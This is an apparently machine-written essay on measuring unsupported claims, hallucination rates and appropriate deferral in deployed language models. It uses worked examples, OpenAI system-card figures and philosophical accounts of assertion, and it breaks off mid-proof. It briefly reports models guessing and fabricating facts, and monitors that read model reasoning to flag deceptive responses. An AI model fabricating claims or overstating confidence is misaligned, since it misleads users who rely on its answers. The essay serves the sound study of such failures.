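# Measuring unsupported claims and appropriate deferral in deployed language models

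## What is being measured between a draft and a reader

A language model that answers questions for the public or a company's staff usually works inside a larger system. The system retrieves evidence, passes it to the model, checks the model's output, and then sends an answer or declines to give one. Measuring unsupported claims and deferral means counting, for the whole system, how often people receive claims that the available evidence did not support, how often they or their software act on those claims, and how often the system withholds an answer when it should.

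The *generator* is the language model that writes a draft answer. The *gate* determines whether the draft is released unchanged, released with changes, or withheld. It can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, a second model or a person. The *released answer* is the text that the user or a downstream program receives. The draft and the released answer may be identical, but only the released answer can mislead its recipient, so an error rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it covers drafts or released answers.

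A claim is a *licensed assertion* if the evidence the system had when it answered supports it to a declared standard. An *unlicensed assertion* presents a claim as settled without that support. Either may turn out to be true or false. *Low evidence* means that the available evidence does not settle the question to the declared standard, because it is missing, partial, stale or conflicting. *Deferral* means withholding an answer for lack of evidence, whether by saying so, asking for more or passing the case on. Refusals on safety or policy grounds should be counted separately, though researchers often pool them with deferrals. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for both.

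### One question from query to action

In an invented case, an employee asks her company's assistant for the last day she can claim expenses for a trip that ended on 14 March.

Errors can start with the query. A user may work for one of two national offices with different rules and not say which. The system may also rewrite her question before it searches and drop the date she gave. Saving her exact words next to the search the system ran would show either fault.

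The search then returns a travel policy that allows 90 days, which gives 12 June. The search does not show that the finance department replaced that policy in February with one that allows 60 days, which gives 13 May. The claim "12 June" is therefore false, but it is licensed if the operator requires only a matching passage from a company policy. If the operator requires a passage from the policy now in force, the claim is unlicensed, because nobody established that the passage was current. If the system logged the retrieved passages with version numbers and times, an auditor could compare them with the history of the document store.

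*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives a formal account of when a system may rely on a message, starting from a similar fault. An agent checks a woman's passport application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The check is still in the agent's context and still true of the earlier version, but the agent isn't justified in relying on it for the edited one. The paper also separates four states that a single confidence score would combine. Evidence may support a claim, support its negation, support both, or support neither. Conflicting evidence supports both, while missing evidence supports neither, and a system has to distinguish these two cases to explain to a user why it is deferring.

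In the expenses desk example, the generator writes, "You have until 12 June, and finance usually accepts late claims." No passage mentions late expense claims, so the draft contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim. An auditor who counts answers will therefore get a different figure from one who counts claims. To show the fault, an auditor needs a copy of the draft from before the gate and the passages the generator was given. Operators who keep only the final text cannot find out how many bad drafts the gate caught.

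A gate between a draft and its reader can pass bad drafts and block good ones, and what counts as either error depends on a setting someone chose. *FactReview* (2026), a system for checking claims in scientific papers under review, offers three levels, which differ in how many of the checks that apply to a claim must return sufficient supporting evidence. The lenient level requires one, the moderate level two thirds (rounded up), and the strict level all of them. If four of five checks return sufficient evidence, the claim passes the moderate level and fails the strict one; if three do, it passes only the lenient level. An administrator who changes the level can therefore change whether a claim counts as "supported" even though the evidence stays the same.

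A gate can also work from a score. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system for reasoning about labour law, admits a claim when its trust score reaches a threshold τ. Its designers set τ in advance from *n* labelled examples, taking the smallest value that satisfies

n/(n+1) × R̂(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α,

where R̂(τ) is the share of false accepts on the labelled examples and α is the rate the operator will tolerate. With α at 5% and 99 examples, the observed rate must stay at or below about 4%. With 18 examples no threshold can qualify, since 1/19 alone exceeds 5%, and the gate then rejects every claim. The bound holds on average, and only for future claims that resemble the labelled ones in the statistical sense of being exchangeable with them. A separate checker then strips any claim whose quoted words do not appear verbatim in the cited text. That would catch an invented quotation, but the out-of-date 90-day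 rule would pass, because the old policy really does contain those words.

Designers also differ on what happens to a failed draft. *Theoria* (2026), a verifier for step-by-step reasoning, either certifies an answer or declines it, and never releases a declined answer with a low confidence score. The argument for this is that a score leaves the user to decide how much risk to bear. Under either design, the useful record consists of the draft that reached the gate, the decision, the reason for it, and the threshold or level in force at the time.

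The text can change again after the gate. A phone screen may cut off a caveat, or an email digest may shorten "probably 12 June, please confirm" to "12 June". Detecting these changes requires checking the text as displayed.

Finally, the employee puts the task off until June and loses the money. An *unwarranted action* is a decision or step that a person or program takes because of an unlicensed assertion. To show that she took one, the auditor needs evidence that she read the answer and relied on it, as well as the timestamp on her late claim, because she might have waited until June anyway. When the reader is a program, the log at least records the action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives a test for that case. An agent's action is licensed if, before the user loses the chance to object, one of three conditions is met for every claim that the request takes for granted: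 the agent has observed that the claim holds, the user has decided the point, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone. An agent that is told to cancel "my reservation" and finds two may ask which one to cancel, or cancel one and mention the other while the cancellation can still be undone. This test is more permissive than the standard for assertions, because the agent may take a reversible action before it has the evidence.

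*Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes what to write down when people have to act on a claim that remains unsettled. Its example of a good record, for a label on which annotators disagreed, includes the dissenting vote and the policy criterion used to decide the label, and lists a language model's output as evidence rather than as the decision.

Most of these records fit one format. For every event in a system, Alglave and Cousot log the component that produced the message, the context and sources it had, the supporting evidence, the authority for the step and the time. When the system asserts a claim that fails their conditions, they call it a *reliance failure* and classify it. The accepted facts of the domain may refute the claim or neither support nor refute it, or the source may be good but not bear on the claim. The operator must supply the accepted facts and the link between a message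 and its claims. The framework doesn't extract claims from ordinary prose, so a *grader*, which can be a person or a model, still has to read "finance usually accepts late claims" and decide what it asserts and whether a passage backs it. The grader labels answers as licensed, unlicensed, correct or wrong.

### Saying as doing

"Performative metrics" is a convenient but nonstandard label for measures of what a system does by speaking. The adjective comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose 1955 Harvard lectures became the book *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin began by contrasting utterances that describe with utterances that do something, such as promising. He gave up the contrast partway through because a person who says "I state that..." is doing both. He replaced it with a distinction between three kinds of act, which has become close to canonical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia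 of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). The locutionary act is saying the words. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as stating, promising or warning. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) distinguishes three acts when a model writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to any calendar: producing the sentence, asserting it, which carries a claim to know, and leading the user to rely on it. Each act corresponds to something that can be counted. A draft in a log is only a sentence. A released answer that presents the matter as settled is an assertion, or at least functions as one. An employee's missed deadline is an effect. Deferring is also an act and can go wrong in the same way, since "I have no policy on this" is itself a claim about the evidence.

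The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses "performative" more strictly, for sentences that name the act they perform, such as "I assert that George is the culprit". Assistants seldom write like that, so the label borrows Austin's wider idea. The machine-learning term "performative prediction" has another meaning and refers to forecasts that change the outcome they forecast. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Speech Acts* gives a similar example, in which an upbeat statement from the US Federal Reserve can help to produce the conditions it describes.

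Many philosophers doubt that a language model can assert anything. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) require that a speaker's outputs have the function of describing and that the people who deal with the speaker be able to sanction it. They allow that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement, but argue that these models fail the second. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that assertion requires a kind of respect. A cooperative speaker takes the listener's aims into account, which obliges the listener to do the same. Users have no such obligation to a chatbot and owe it no apology for closing the tab mid-sentence, so he concludes that the chatbot does not show this respect and does not assert anything in his technical sense. Freiman and Miller, whom he quotes, disagree, asking why an airport announcement should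 count as an assertion when it comes from a human employee but not when it comes from a computer doing the same job.

Graders can count unsupported claims without deciding whether language models really make assertions. Almotahari grants a colloquial sense of "assertion" that covers any broadly declarative speech, which is enough for grading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that accounts of assertion distinguish its deep nature from the surface properties by which a competent speaker recognises it, such as a sentence in the indicative mood. Graders work from these surface properties. Alglave and Cousot's framework requires even less, since it uses assertion to pick out the claims that a system presents for a user to rely on, without appeal to anything in the model's mind. The employee's financial loss is also the same whichever philosophical account is right. Nor does measuring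 support commit anyone to the further norm that a machine should make no categorical claim without evidence, which is the sort of constraint *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes for public machine speech.

Two of the philosophers' points do carry over to measurement. The first is that asserting a sentence differs from reading it out. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences of the form "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which nobody can sensibly assert. When the context had the speaker reading the first half from a worksheet, the models' acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average with reasoning switched on, against 6 points for an ordinary sentence. The researchers still concluded that the models were recalling a rule about such sentences rather than reasoning about the speaker. The distinction matters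 to a grader whatever goes on inside the model, because an outdated passage fully supports "The policy I found allows 90 days", which only reports a document, while "You have until 12 June" needs further support. The second point comes from a forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, which objects that model text has no author who stakes a reputation on it or can take follow-up questions. If so, the records have to supply the information that a grader could otherwise get by questioning a witness.

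### A thousand questions

In this invented example, an assistant receives 1,000 questions, each needing one claim. The available evidence settles 800 of them, and the other 200 have low evidence. The generator itself defers on 80 of those 200. Otherwise it writes a draft, and if the gate blocks the draft, the user gets a deferral.

| | Drafts | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence settles the question, claim supported | 760 | 38 | 722 |
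| Evidence settles the question, claim unsupported | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Low evidence, claim unsupported | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| Total | 920 | 150 | 770 |

Users receive 48 unlicensed answers, 12 to questions the evidence could have settled and 36 to questions it could not. There are 230 deferrals, 80 from the generator and 150 from the gate.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed-release rate | 48 / 770 | 6.2% |
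| Escape rate | 48 / 160 | 30% |
| Deferral rate | 230 / 1,000 | 23% |
| Share of low-evidence questions deferred | (80 + 84) / 200 | 82% |
| Share of deferrals made under low evidence | 164 / 230 | 71% |
| Over-deferral rate | (38 + 28) / 800 | 8.25% |

The *unlicensed-release rate* is the share of released answers that are unlicensed. It is useful to someone reading an answer, and here it is 6.2%, so roughly one released answer in sixteen lacks support. The *escape rate* is the share of unlicensed drafts that the gate lets through. It is useful to the engineer who maintains the gate, and here it is 30%, or 48 of 160 drafts. Both rates have the same numerator, the 48 unlicensed answers that were released. An engineer who saw only the 6.2% might think the gate catches nearly every unlicensed draft, but the rate is low mostly because 760 of the generator's 920 drafts were good. Without a gate,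 160 of the 920 answers, or 17.4%, would be unlicensed.

If every deferral went to a support team, the team would look at the deferral rate. Its complement is *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, here 77%. Neither figure shows whether the system deferred on the right questions.

Two deferral rates are easy to confuse. The system deferred on 82% of the questions that the evidence could not settle, and 71% of the users who got a deferral had asked such a question. The second rate also depends on the mix of questions users ask. If the evidence could not settle only 100 of the 1,000 questions, and the system treated each kind of question exactly as before, it would defer on 82 of them and on about 74 of the other 900. The second rate would then fall from 71% to roughly 52%.

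Real models have shown a wide gap between these two rates. The precision of abstention (the counterpart of the 71%) was close to 1 for most models on most of the datasets in *AbstentionBench* (2025). Average recall (the counterpart of the 82%) was 0.66 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.43 for s1.1 32B, a smaller reasoning model. When these models abstained, they were nearly always right to, but on average o1 failed to abstain on about a third of the questions that called for it, and s1.1 on more than half. Both models are old now, so the levels are of historical interest, but publishing only the precision would have made either model look much better at abstaining than it was.

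*Over-deferral* is deferring on a question that the available evidence would have settled. In 38 of the 66 cases here, the gate wrongly blocked a sound draft. In the other 28, the gate rightly blocked an unsupported draft, but the evidence would have settled the question, so the user went without an answer the system could have given. Those 28 cases correctly count in the gate's favour in the escape rate and against the system in the over-deferral rate. Loosening the gate to reduce over-deferral might release these unsupported drafts. The remedy is a better draft from the same evidence. *Theoria* uses a repair loop with a fixed limit, which returns a failed answer for correction before the system gives up on it.

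Published names do not match these definitions or each other. Wen and colleagues define "abstention rate" as abstentions over all queries, which here gives 23%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same term for the fraction of queries requiring abstention on which the model abstains, which gives 82%. Wen and colleagues also define "abstention recall", but its denominator includes wrong answers to answerable questions as well as queries requiring abstention. If the 12 unsupported releases count as wrong answers, this gives 164 out of 212, or 77%. A reader needs the denominator to tell which of these measures an abstention figure refers to.

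Wen and colleagues conclude that no single metric captures all aspects of performance. The figure people most often need to add is coverage. A system that answered only its 100 easiest questions, all with good support, would have an unlicensed-release rate of zero but a coverage of 10%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy on answered questions, which doesn't show how much coverage was given up to reach it, and proposes comparing systems by their error at the same coverage. If a gate has an adjustable threshold, one can plot error against coverage across its settings. A similar plot for the invented assistant, with unlicensed releases in place of errors, would have two known points, 17.4% at 92% coverage with the gate off and 6.2% at 77% coverage with it on.

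The tables don't show whether an answer is true. Some of the 722 licensed answers may be false, if the policy or record behind them was wrong, and some of the 48 may be true by luck.

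## The view that false statements are what should be counted

People who want to score released answers by their truth start from cases like that of the employee who read "12 June". She lost her money because the date was wrong, even though a company policy supported it. Users act on what an answer tells them, and a false answer can make them lose time or money whatever documents the system had retrieved. Counting false statements also catches faults from every part of the system. An outdated policy, a misread passage, an invented detail or a caveat lost on a phone screen can each leave a user with a false belief, and a checker can find the error by comparing the displayed text with the facts, without knowing where it arose.

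Such a checker doesn't need the operator's cooperation. An auditor can judge whether a claim is true with just the released text and a reliable reference, whereas judging whether it was licensed takes records that usually only the operator has. HalluHard, a benchmark that The Decoder covered in *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, tested models from competing companies this way. It used 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a separate model played the user and asked two follow-ups. With web search on, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 38.2%. Newer models have replaced both, but outsiders can repeat the test on any model they can query. They can't check claims about facts they have no access to, such as a private company's expenses policy.

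Truth also gives different systems a common standard. A setting in *FactReview* can determine whether a claim counts as supported, but it can't change whether the deadline was 13 May. If two assistants search different document stores, the same sentence may be supported by one store and not the other, even though its truth is the same for every reader.

### From conversations to an error rate

A researcher first samples conversations. A random sample of everything users ask lets her estimate how often ordinary users encounter false statements. A sample of hard topics or past failures shows how a model performs on those, and usually gives a higher rate of false statements. Developers who want figures before a release can have the new model answer prompts from real conversations, so a rate on "production traffic" may describe answers that no user received.

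She then splits each answer into claims, leaving out greetings and opinions. "The museum opens at nine, closes on Mondays and charges €12" contains three claims. How finely she splits matters, because a grader who counts "opens at nine except on Mondays" as one claim will have a smaller denominator than one who counts it as two.

Developers now largely leave the next step, checking the claims, to models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one example in detail, for long answers to prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. OpenAI had its o3 model list every factual claim relevant to the prompt. It then gave another instance of o3 the prompt, the full answer and the claims in batches of ten, and that instance searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The error rate depends on how the unsure claims are counted. If 5 claims in 100 are marked false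 and 10 unsure, the rate is 5% of all claims, 5.6% of the claims the grader could settle, or 15% if unsure counts as wrong.

Finally, she aggregates the results over a large sample. The per-claim rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and the per-response rate is the share of responses that contain an error. If the museum really charges €14, this response has one wrong claim out of three and counts as one response with an error.

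### What OpenAI found on ChatGPT traffic in 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI tested four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled. A grading model with web access checked the answers for major and minor factual errors. People who independently judged the claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last two are calculated from them.

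| Model | Claims incorrect | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 | 66% |

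The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3, and the faster gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o. All four are now several generations old, but the figures are a useful starting point because they give actual rates on ordinary traffic.

The per-claim error rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than o3's, and its per-response error rate was 78% lower. Its answers still contained almost as many correct claims, with an average of 7.2 against 7.7 for o3. The drop was larger for the newer fast model, whose answers contained 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's. Without the counts of correct claims, a reader couldn't tell whether a model had become more accurate or had just made fewer claims.

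The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. Compared with GPT-4o, o3 made more claims and was slightly more accurate per claim but slightly less accurate per response. These differences may be noise.

The number of claims in an answer connects the two rates. If a share *p* of claims is wrong, an answer makes *n* claims, and each claim has the same independent chance of being wrong, then the chance that the answer contains at least one error is

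1 − (1 − p)^n.

An average answer from gpt-5-thinking contains 7.2 correct claims, which are 95.5% of the total, so it makes about 7.5 claims in all. The formula gives 1 − 0.955^7.5, or about 29%. The published per-response figure was 4.8%, about a sixth of that.

Part of the gap arises because the 4.5% covers both minor and major errors, while the 4.8% covers only answers with at least one major error. An answer whose only error is a minor one in a date can raise the first rate but not the second.

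Errors also cluster. A model that has confused two people with the same name will get most of the biography wrong, so ten false claims may all fall in one answer instead of ten. Uneven length also reduces the share of answers with an error, but by less. If half the answers made one claim and half made fourteen, the formula would give 26% on average.

Clustering is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In 100 answers, gpt-5-thinking would make roughly 750 claims, 34 of them wrong. If all 34 fell in the 4.8 answers with a major error, each of those answers would contain about seven wrong claims, nearly all of the 7.5 claims in an average answer. It is more likely that many of the 34 were minor errors in other answers. Based on the published figures, the share of answers with any error could be anywhere from 4.8% to 34%. The 4.8% figure therefore probably understates the chance that an answer contains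 a mistake.

Which rate is more useful depends on how someone uses the answer. The per-claim rate roughly measures the risk to a person looking for one date, while the per-response rate measures the risk to a consultant who forwards the whole answer to a client and would want minor errors counted too.

### How the measure changed after GPT-5

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, describes the same method in almost the same words. The news site Aigazine gave the results as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for that model, so its per-claim rate had fallen by about three quarters while its per-response rate had risen by about half.

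An improvement in the model is unlikely to have produced that pattern. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, but a change in the prompts or the grading seems a more likely cause. At 7.5 claims per answer, a 1.1% error rate means about eight wrong claims per 100 answers. Since 7.3% of answers contained a major error, almost every wrong claim would have to be major and the only wrong claim in its answer. The figures would be easier to reconcile if the December grader split answers into more claims than the August grader did.

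The ratio of the per-response error rate to the per-claim rate isn't stable either. Elite Content Marketer's *AI hallucination statistics* lists error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing off of 10.9% per response and 3.1% per claim, a ratio of about 3.5. With browsing on, the ratio was about seven.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers with search were "without errors". The remaining 8.8% matches the share that Aigazine gave for answers with at least one *major* error, so OpenAI probably counted answers with only minor errors as "without errors".

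In 2026 OpenAI moved away from representative prompts in its hallucination tests and changed the units it used. The tests in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) added two other sets, one of conversations heavy in factual content and one of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

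| Model and date | Prompts | Errors counted per claim | Errors counted per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT traffic | Any | Major |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT traffic | Any | Major |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | Any | Any |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Factual, flagged, high-stakes | Any | Any |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Flagged by users | No such measure | Any, and repeats of the flagged error |
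| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | No such measure | Any, and repeats of the flagged error |

Error rates per claim and per response can differ widely, and GPT-5.5 is the clearest example. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. The 23% figure is ambiguous. Read literally, it means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, which is possible only if at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct on these prompts. OpenAI may instead have meant that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%.

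To see how the second reading could work, suppose the old model makes 8 claims per answer and gets 10% of them wrong, while the new one makes 10 and gets 7.7% wrong. If errors are independent, 57% of the old model's answers contain a mistake and 55% of the new model's do, a relative fall of about 3%. The average number of false claims per answer falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. But the user gets about nine correct claims per answer instead of seven, so whether the new model is better for her depends on whether she wanted the extra ones.

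OpenAI's later comparisons point to further improvement. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, made "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than Sol, with the biggest gains at very low reasoning settings. But OpenAI warned that it expects the absolute rates on these prompts to be much higher than the true rates in production, so they can't be used to continue the series that began with 4.5% and 4.8%.

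Testing on flagged conversations also favours newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, pointed out that a test built from existing failures should give any new model a small edge. If two models are equally accurate but fail on different questions, the newer one will look better on questions the older one failed. The edge should be largest for repeats of the flagged error, since a model that made a mistake once is likely to make it again. This may partly explain why Sol improved much more on repeats than on errors overall. It is also possible that Sol avoided the old mistakes but made different ones.

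OpenAI still tests for some related behaviour on representative traffic, but it counts deceptive responses rather than false ones. In December, it reported that monitors that read the model's reasoning had classed 1.6% of responses as deceptive in pre-release traffic for GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deceptive responses include invented facts and citations, and answers that are more confident than the reasoning behind them. A false answer that the model reached through an honest mistake in its reasoning would not count. On representative prompts, OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, though it suspected that its removal of identifying details had created false positives.

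Anthropic divides the subject differently. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", and the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. These results compare only Anthropic's models, so they can't be used to rank Mythos Preview against Astra.

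The same model's rate of false claims can vary greatly with the choice of prompts. In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking with browsing got at most 1.0% of claims wrong on LongFact and FActScore. Its rate on ChatGPT traffic was 4.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a per-claim rate below 1% in each of five domains OpenAI selected from its traffic, including law and finance, but a rate of 38.2% on HalluHard's deliberately hard conversations. The measured size of an improvement also varies. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, but 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged prompts. Rates are comparable only when the systems answer the same questions and the same grader marks the answers, even though truth may be the same standard for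 every system.

### Lucky guesses

The main objection to counting false statements is that this method rewards a system for unsupported statements that happen to be true. The expenses assistant wrote that finance usually accepts late claims, but no passage supported this. If finance does accept them, the statement is marked correct, just as it would be if the assistant had found it in the policy. The objector thinks the assistant should not have made the statement and that the user was merely lucky.

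Supporters of counting false statements can reply that the user was not misled, and that the purpose of the count was to prevent people from being misled. They can add that a system that habitually guesses will not keep guessing correctly over a large sample. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, o4-mini declined to answer only 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. If the difference comes mainly from guessing, as OpenAI suggests, guessing raised o4-mini's share of right answers by two percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 49. A ranking by right answers would put o4-mini first, which is why some researchers want scores that penalise guessing. A count of false statements already ranks it far behind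 gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The gap between the two models' error rates is also much narrower when only the questions each model answered are counted. The rates are 75% and 26% of all questions, but 76% and 54% of answered questions.

This defence works on SimpleQA, where guesses are usually wrong, but it is weaker where guesses are usually right. An assistant could serve 100 companies and tell every employee, without opening any policy, that they have 90 days to claim expenses. If 95 of the companies do allow 90 days and their employees all ask equally often, 5% of its answers are false. A second assistant reads the company's current policy before each answer but misreads it 5% of the time, so its error rate is the same. Someone who counts only false statements can accept this tie, since both assistants misled the same number of people. But as some of the 95 companies change their policies, the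 first assistant's error rate will rise while the second's stays near 5%, and the original count gives no way to predict which assistant will get worse. Evaluators would have to keep sampling answers, and they would see the rise only after employees had started to receive the wrong deadline.

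## The view that claims without evidence are what should be counted

An auditor who counted unsupported claims would give very different scores to the two assistants that tied at a 5% error rate. Every answer from the assistant that never opens a policy is unsupported, compared with about 5% of answers from the assistant that reads the policy each time. The auditor can see this difference in the first week's logs, before any company changes its policy.

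Supporters of this count also point out that an auditor can judge whether a claim was supported as soon as the system makes it, whereas the truth can take years to come out. If a system accuses a minister of taking a bribe, the evidence it had is fixed at that moment, and anyone with the logs can examine it without waiting to learn whether he took the bribe.

Evidence also gives the user something to challenge. An employee who is told only "12 June" can only accept or reject the date. If the answer also names the policy the date comes from, she may remember that finance replaced that policy in February.

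Counting unsupported claims can give a very different result from counting contradicted ones. In an audit of a synthetic memoir, 354 of 366 days (96.7%) failed verification, but the record contradicted only 5.2%. The contradictions give a minimum for how much of the memoir was false. The other failures show only that the record did not confirm the text, and a thin record would produce many such failures even for an honest diary.

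### When evidence supports a claim

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) gave an early formal answer. A model satisfies *evidential closure* if everything it writes means the same as some claim for which it has evidence. Bouyamourn calls such a model faithful, and it is also factual if its evidence is correct.

Bouyamourn argues that ordinary language models can't guarantee either property. They learn which words are likely to follow others but don't observe whether the events a sentence describes took place, so the same sentence can be the most probable one whether it is true or false. Training only on true sentences doesn't solve this, because a model also writes new sentences that resemble the true ones without meaning the same thing. This argument rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often models go wrong. His remedy is to discard any output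 that doesn't paraphrase something in the evidence.

Paraphrase is too narrow a test in some cases. For example, the travel policy now in force allows 60 days, but the assistant has to work out the date 13 May from the date of the trip because no document contains it. Paraphrase is also too loose a test, because a system can restate a rule perfectly and apply it to the wrong person.

Law has many cases of the second kind. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) describes a user who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. An assistant says yes and cites the rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. The rule is real and on topic, but the next paragraph of the same rules allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

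Taranukhin and Shwartz call the missing property *legal warrant*. A source warrants a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances, is current, and has the legal status the system gives it. A dissenting opinion, for instance, can't warrant a statement about what the law requires. They count a claim as supported if the source states it directly or if it follows from the source by an explicit inference, so a similar standard for company policies could allow the calculation that gives 13 May.

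Alglave and Cousot propose a stricter test that checks an asserted claim at three levels. The accepted facts of the domain must justify the claim, the selected sources must justify the item of information that the message refers to, and the messages in the system's current context must justify the message itself. These facts, sources and messages must not also justify the opposite. A valid link must also connect the source item to that particular claim.

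They illustrate the link with a passport app that stores the same thumbnail for a clear scan and a blurred one. The thumbnail came from the clear scan, so it can support the claim that the clear scan is readable, but not the same claim about the blurred scan.

Alglave and Cousot set further conditions for a system to be justified in acting on a claim. The evidence must still be current, the system must have authority to act, and the change it proposes must be permissible. Correctly checking a passport form, for example, doesn't give an app permission to submit it.

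The first of the three levels makes truth, or at least the best available account of it, part of the test again, so an answer based on the outdated travel policy would fail. Alglave and Cousot note that the running system need not have access to the accepted facts. An auditor who uses their test may therefore fail a claim because of facts the system could not access, so the test is stricter than checking whether the system's own evidence supported the claim.

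### Jülich's certificate rule

An auditor could run all of these tests without the user seeing the result. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Michael Jülich argues that this isn't enough when an answer could affect matters such as public debate, legal status, health or liberty. In these high-stakes settings, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined".

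In his fictional example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary who leased out federal oil reserves engaged in serious corruption. The declared standard splits the allegation into parts, which include favourable lease terms, a benefit worth at least $500,000, and an exchange of one for the other. At first the records establish only that the secretary held office and awarded the leases. The estimated benefit is between $300,000 and $800,000, so it may or may not reach the threshold, and no official body has found an exchange. The chatbot returns Undetermined and lists what is missing.

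A congressional committee then reports, citing subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony, that the secretary took payments in return for favourable terms. The new records narrow the estimate to between $760,000 and $840,000. Every part of the allegation now has support, so the chatbot may assert it.

Jülich's certificate contains the claim, the evidence that establishes it, the assumptions and scope, the date, and where the evidence came from. An authentic source is not enough, since a genuine committee report about one lease would not support a claim about another. The operator must also state who can ask for a re-examination, what they can challenge, and how a successful challenge changes the answer.

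The system then gives each claim one of three statuses:

- **Licensed assertion:** an adequate certificate establishes the claim, and none establishes its negation.
- **Licensed denial:** an adequate certificate establishes the negation, and none establishes the claim.
- **Undetermined:** neither side has an adequate certificate, or both do.

These statuses describe what the system is justified in saying, and an undetermined claim may well be true. Denying a claim is often harder to justify than asserting it. The chatbot can assert corruption if it has evidence of one payment that meets every part of the standard, but it can deny corruption only if its evidence rules out any such payment. A classifier that answered "no" whenever its corruption score was low would deny corruption without that evidence.

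The system must also give a reason for each Undetermined result. Public evidence may be missing, a certificate may fail one of the requirements, the numerical bounds may be too wide, the search may have run out of time or computing power, or two adequate certificates may conflict. An operator needs these reasons to reduce the number of undetermined cases, since more computing power won't produce a missing record.

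Jülich argues that a chatbot needs more than a record of being right nearly always, because that record covers a class of answers and a citizen needs grounds for the one in front of her. Readers can hold a journalist to account after publication, but there may be nobody to hold to account for a machine's verdict. He also cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to check an answer. Jülich takes this as a reason to require grounds before the system gives an answer. It is also a reason to doubt that many citizens would open a certificate, so most of the benefit would probably come from the auditors and journalists who did.

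### Why a third status is needed

Jülich supports the third status with a short proof, which he calls a design lemma. Suppose an operator promises that a chatbot will answer yes or no to every question in its declared scope, and that it will have a valid certificate for every answer.

1. Choose any question in the scope and run the chatbot. By the first promise, it stops within its budget and answers yes or no.
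2. By the second promise, its log contains a certificate that establishes the answer. If the answer is no, the certificate refutes the claim, which takes more than a failure to find support.
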